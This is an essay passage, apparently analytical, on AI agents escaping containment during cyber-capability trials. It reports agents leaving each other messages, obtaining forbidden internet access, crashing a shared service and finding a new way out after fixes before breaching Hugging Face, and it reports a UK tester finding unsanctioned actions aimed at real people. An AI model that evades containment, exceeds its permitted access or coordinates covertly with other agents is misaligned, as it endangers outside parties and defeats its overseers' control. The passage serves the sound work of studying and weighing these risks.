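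Somebody also has to act on what people learn from a trial. Agents were leaving each other messages in May, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity brought down the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

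Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these were ordinary management failures that companies can correct. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

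According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI, a careful tester, also found 19 separate unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 during its own tests. Some were directed at real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, so they had not escaped from anything. For that reason, the programmer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising.

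Testers set up trials this way because they can't see what an agent would do with internet access unless it has that access, and they can't measure a model's full ability while it is blocked. Simulations such as the one AISI used for Astra avoid some of the danger, but they have to be convincing enough for an agent to behave as it would outside. When agents can break into other people's computers, a more realistic trial screens them better but also puts people outside the trial at greater risk.
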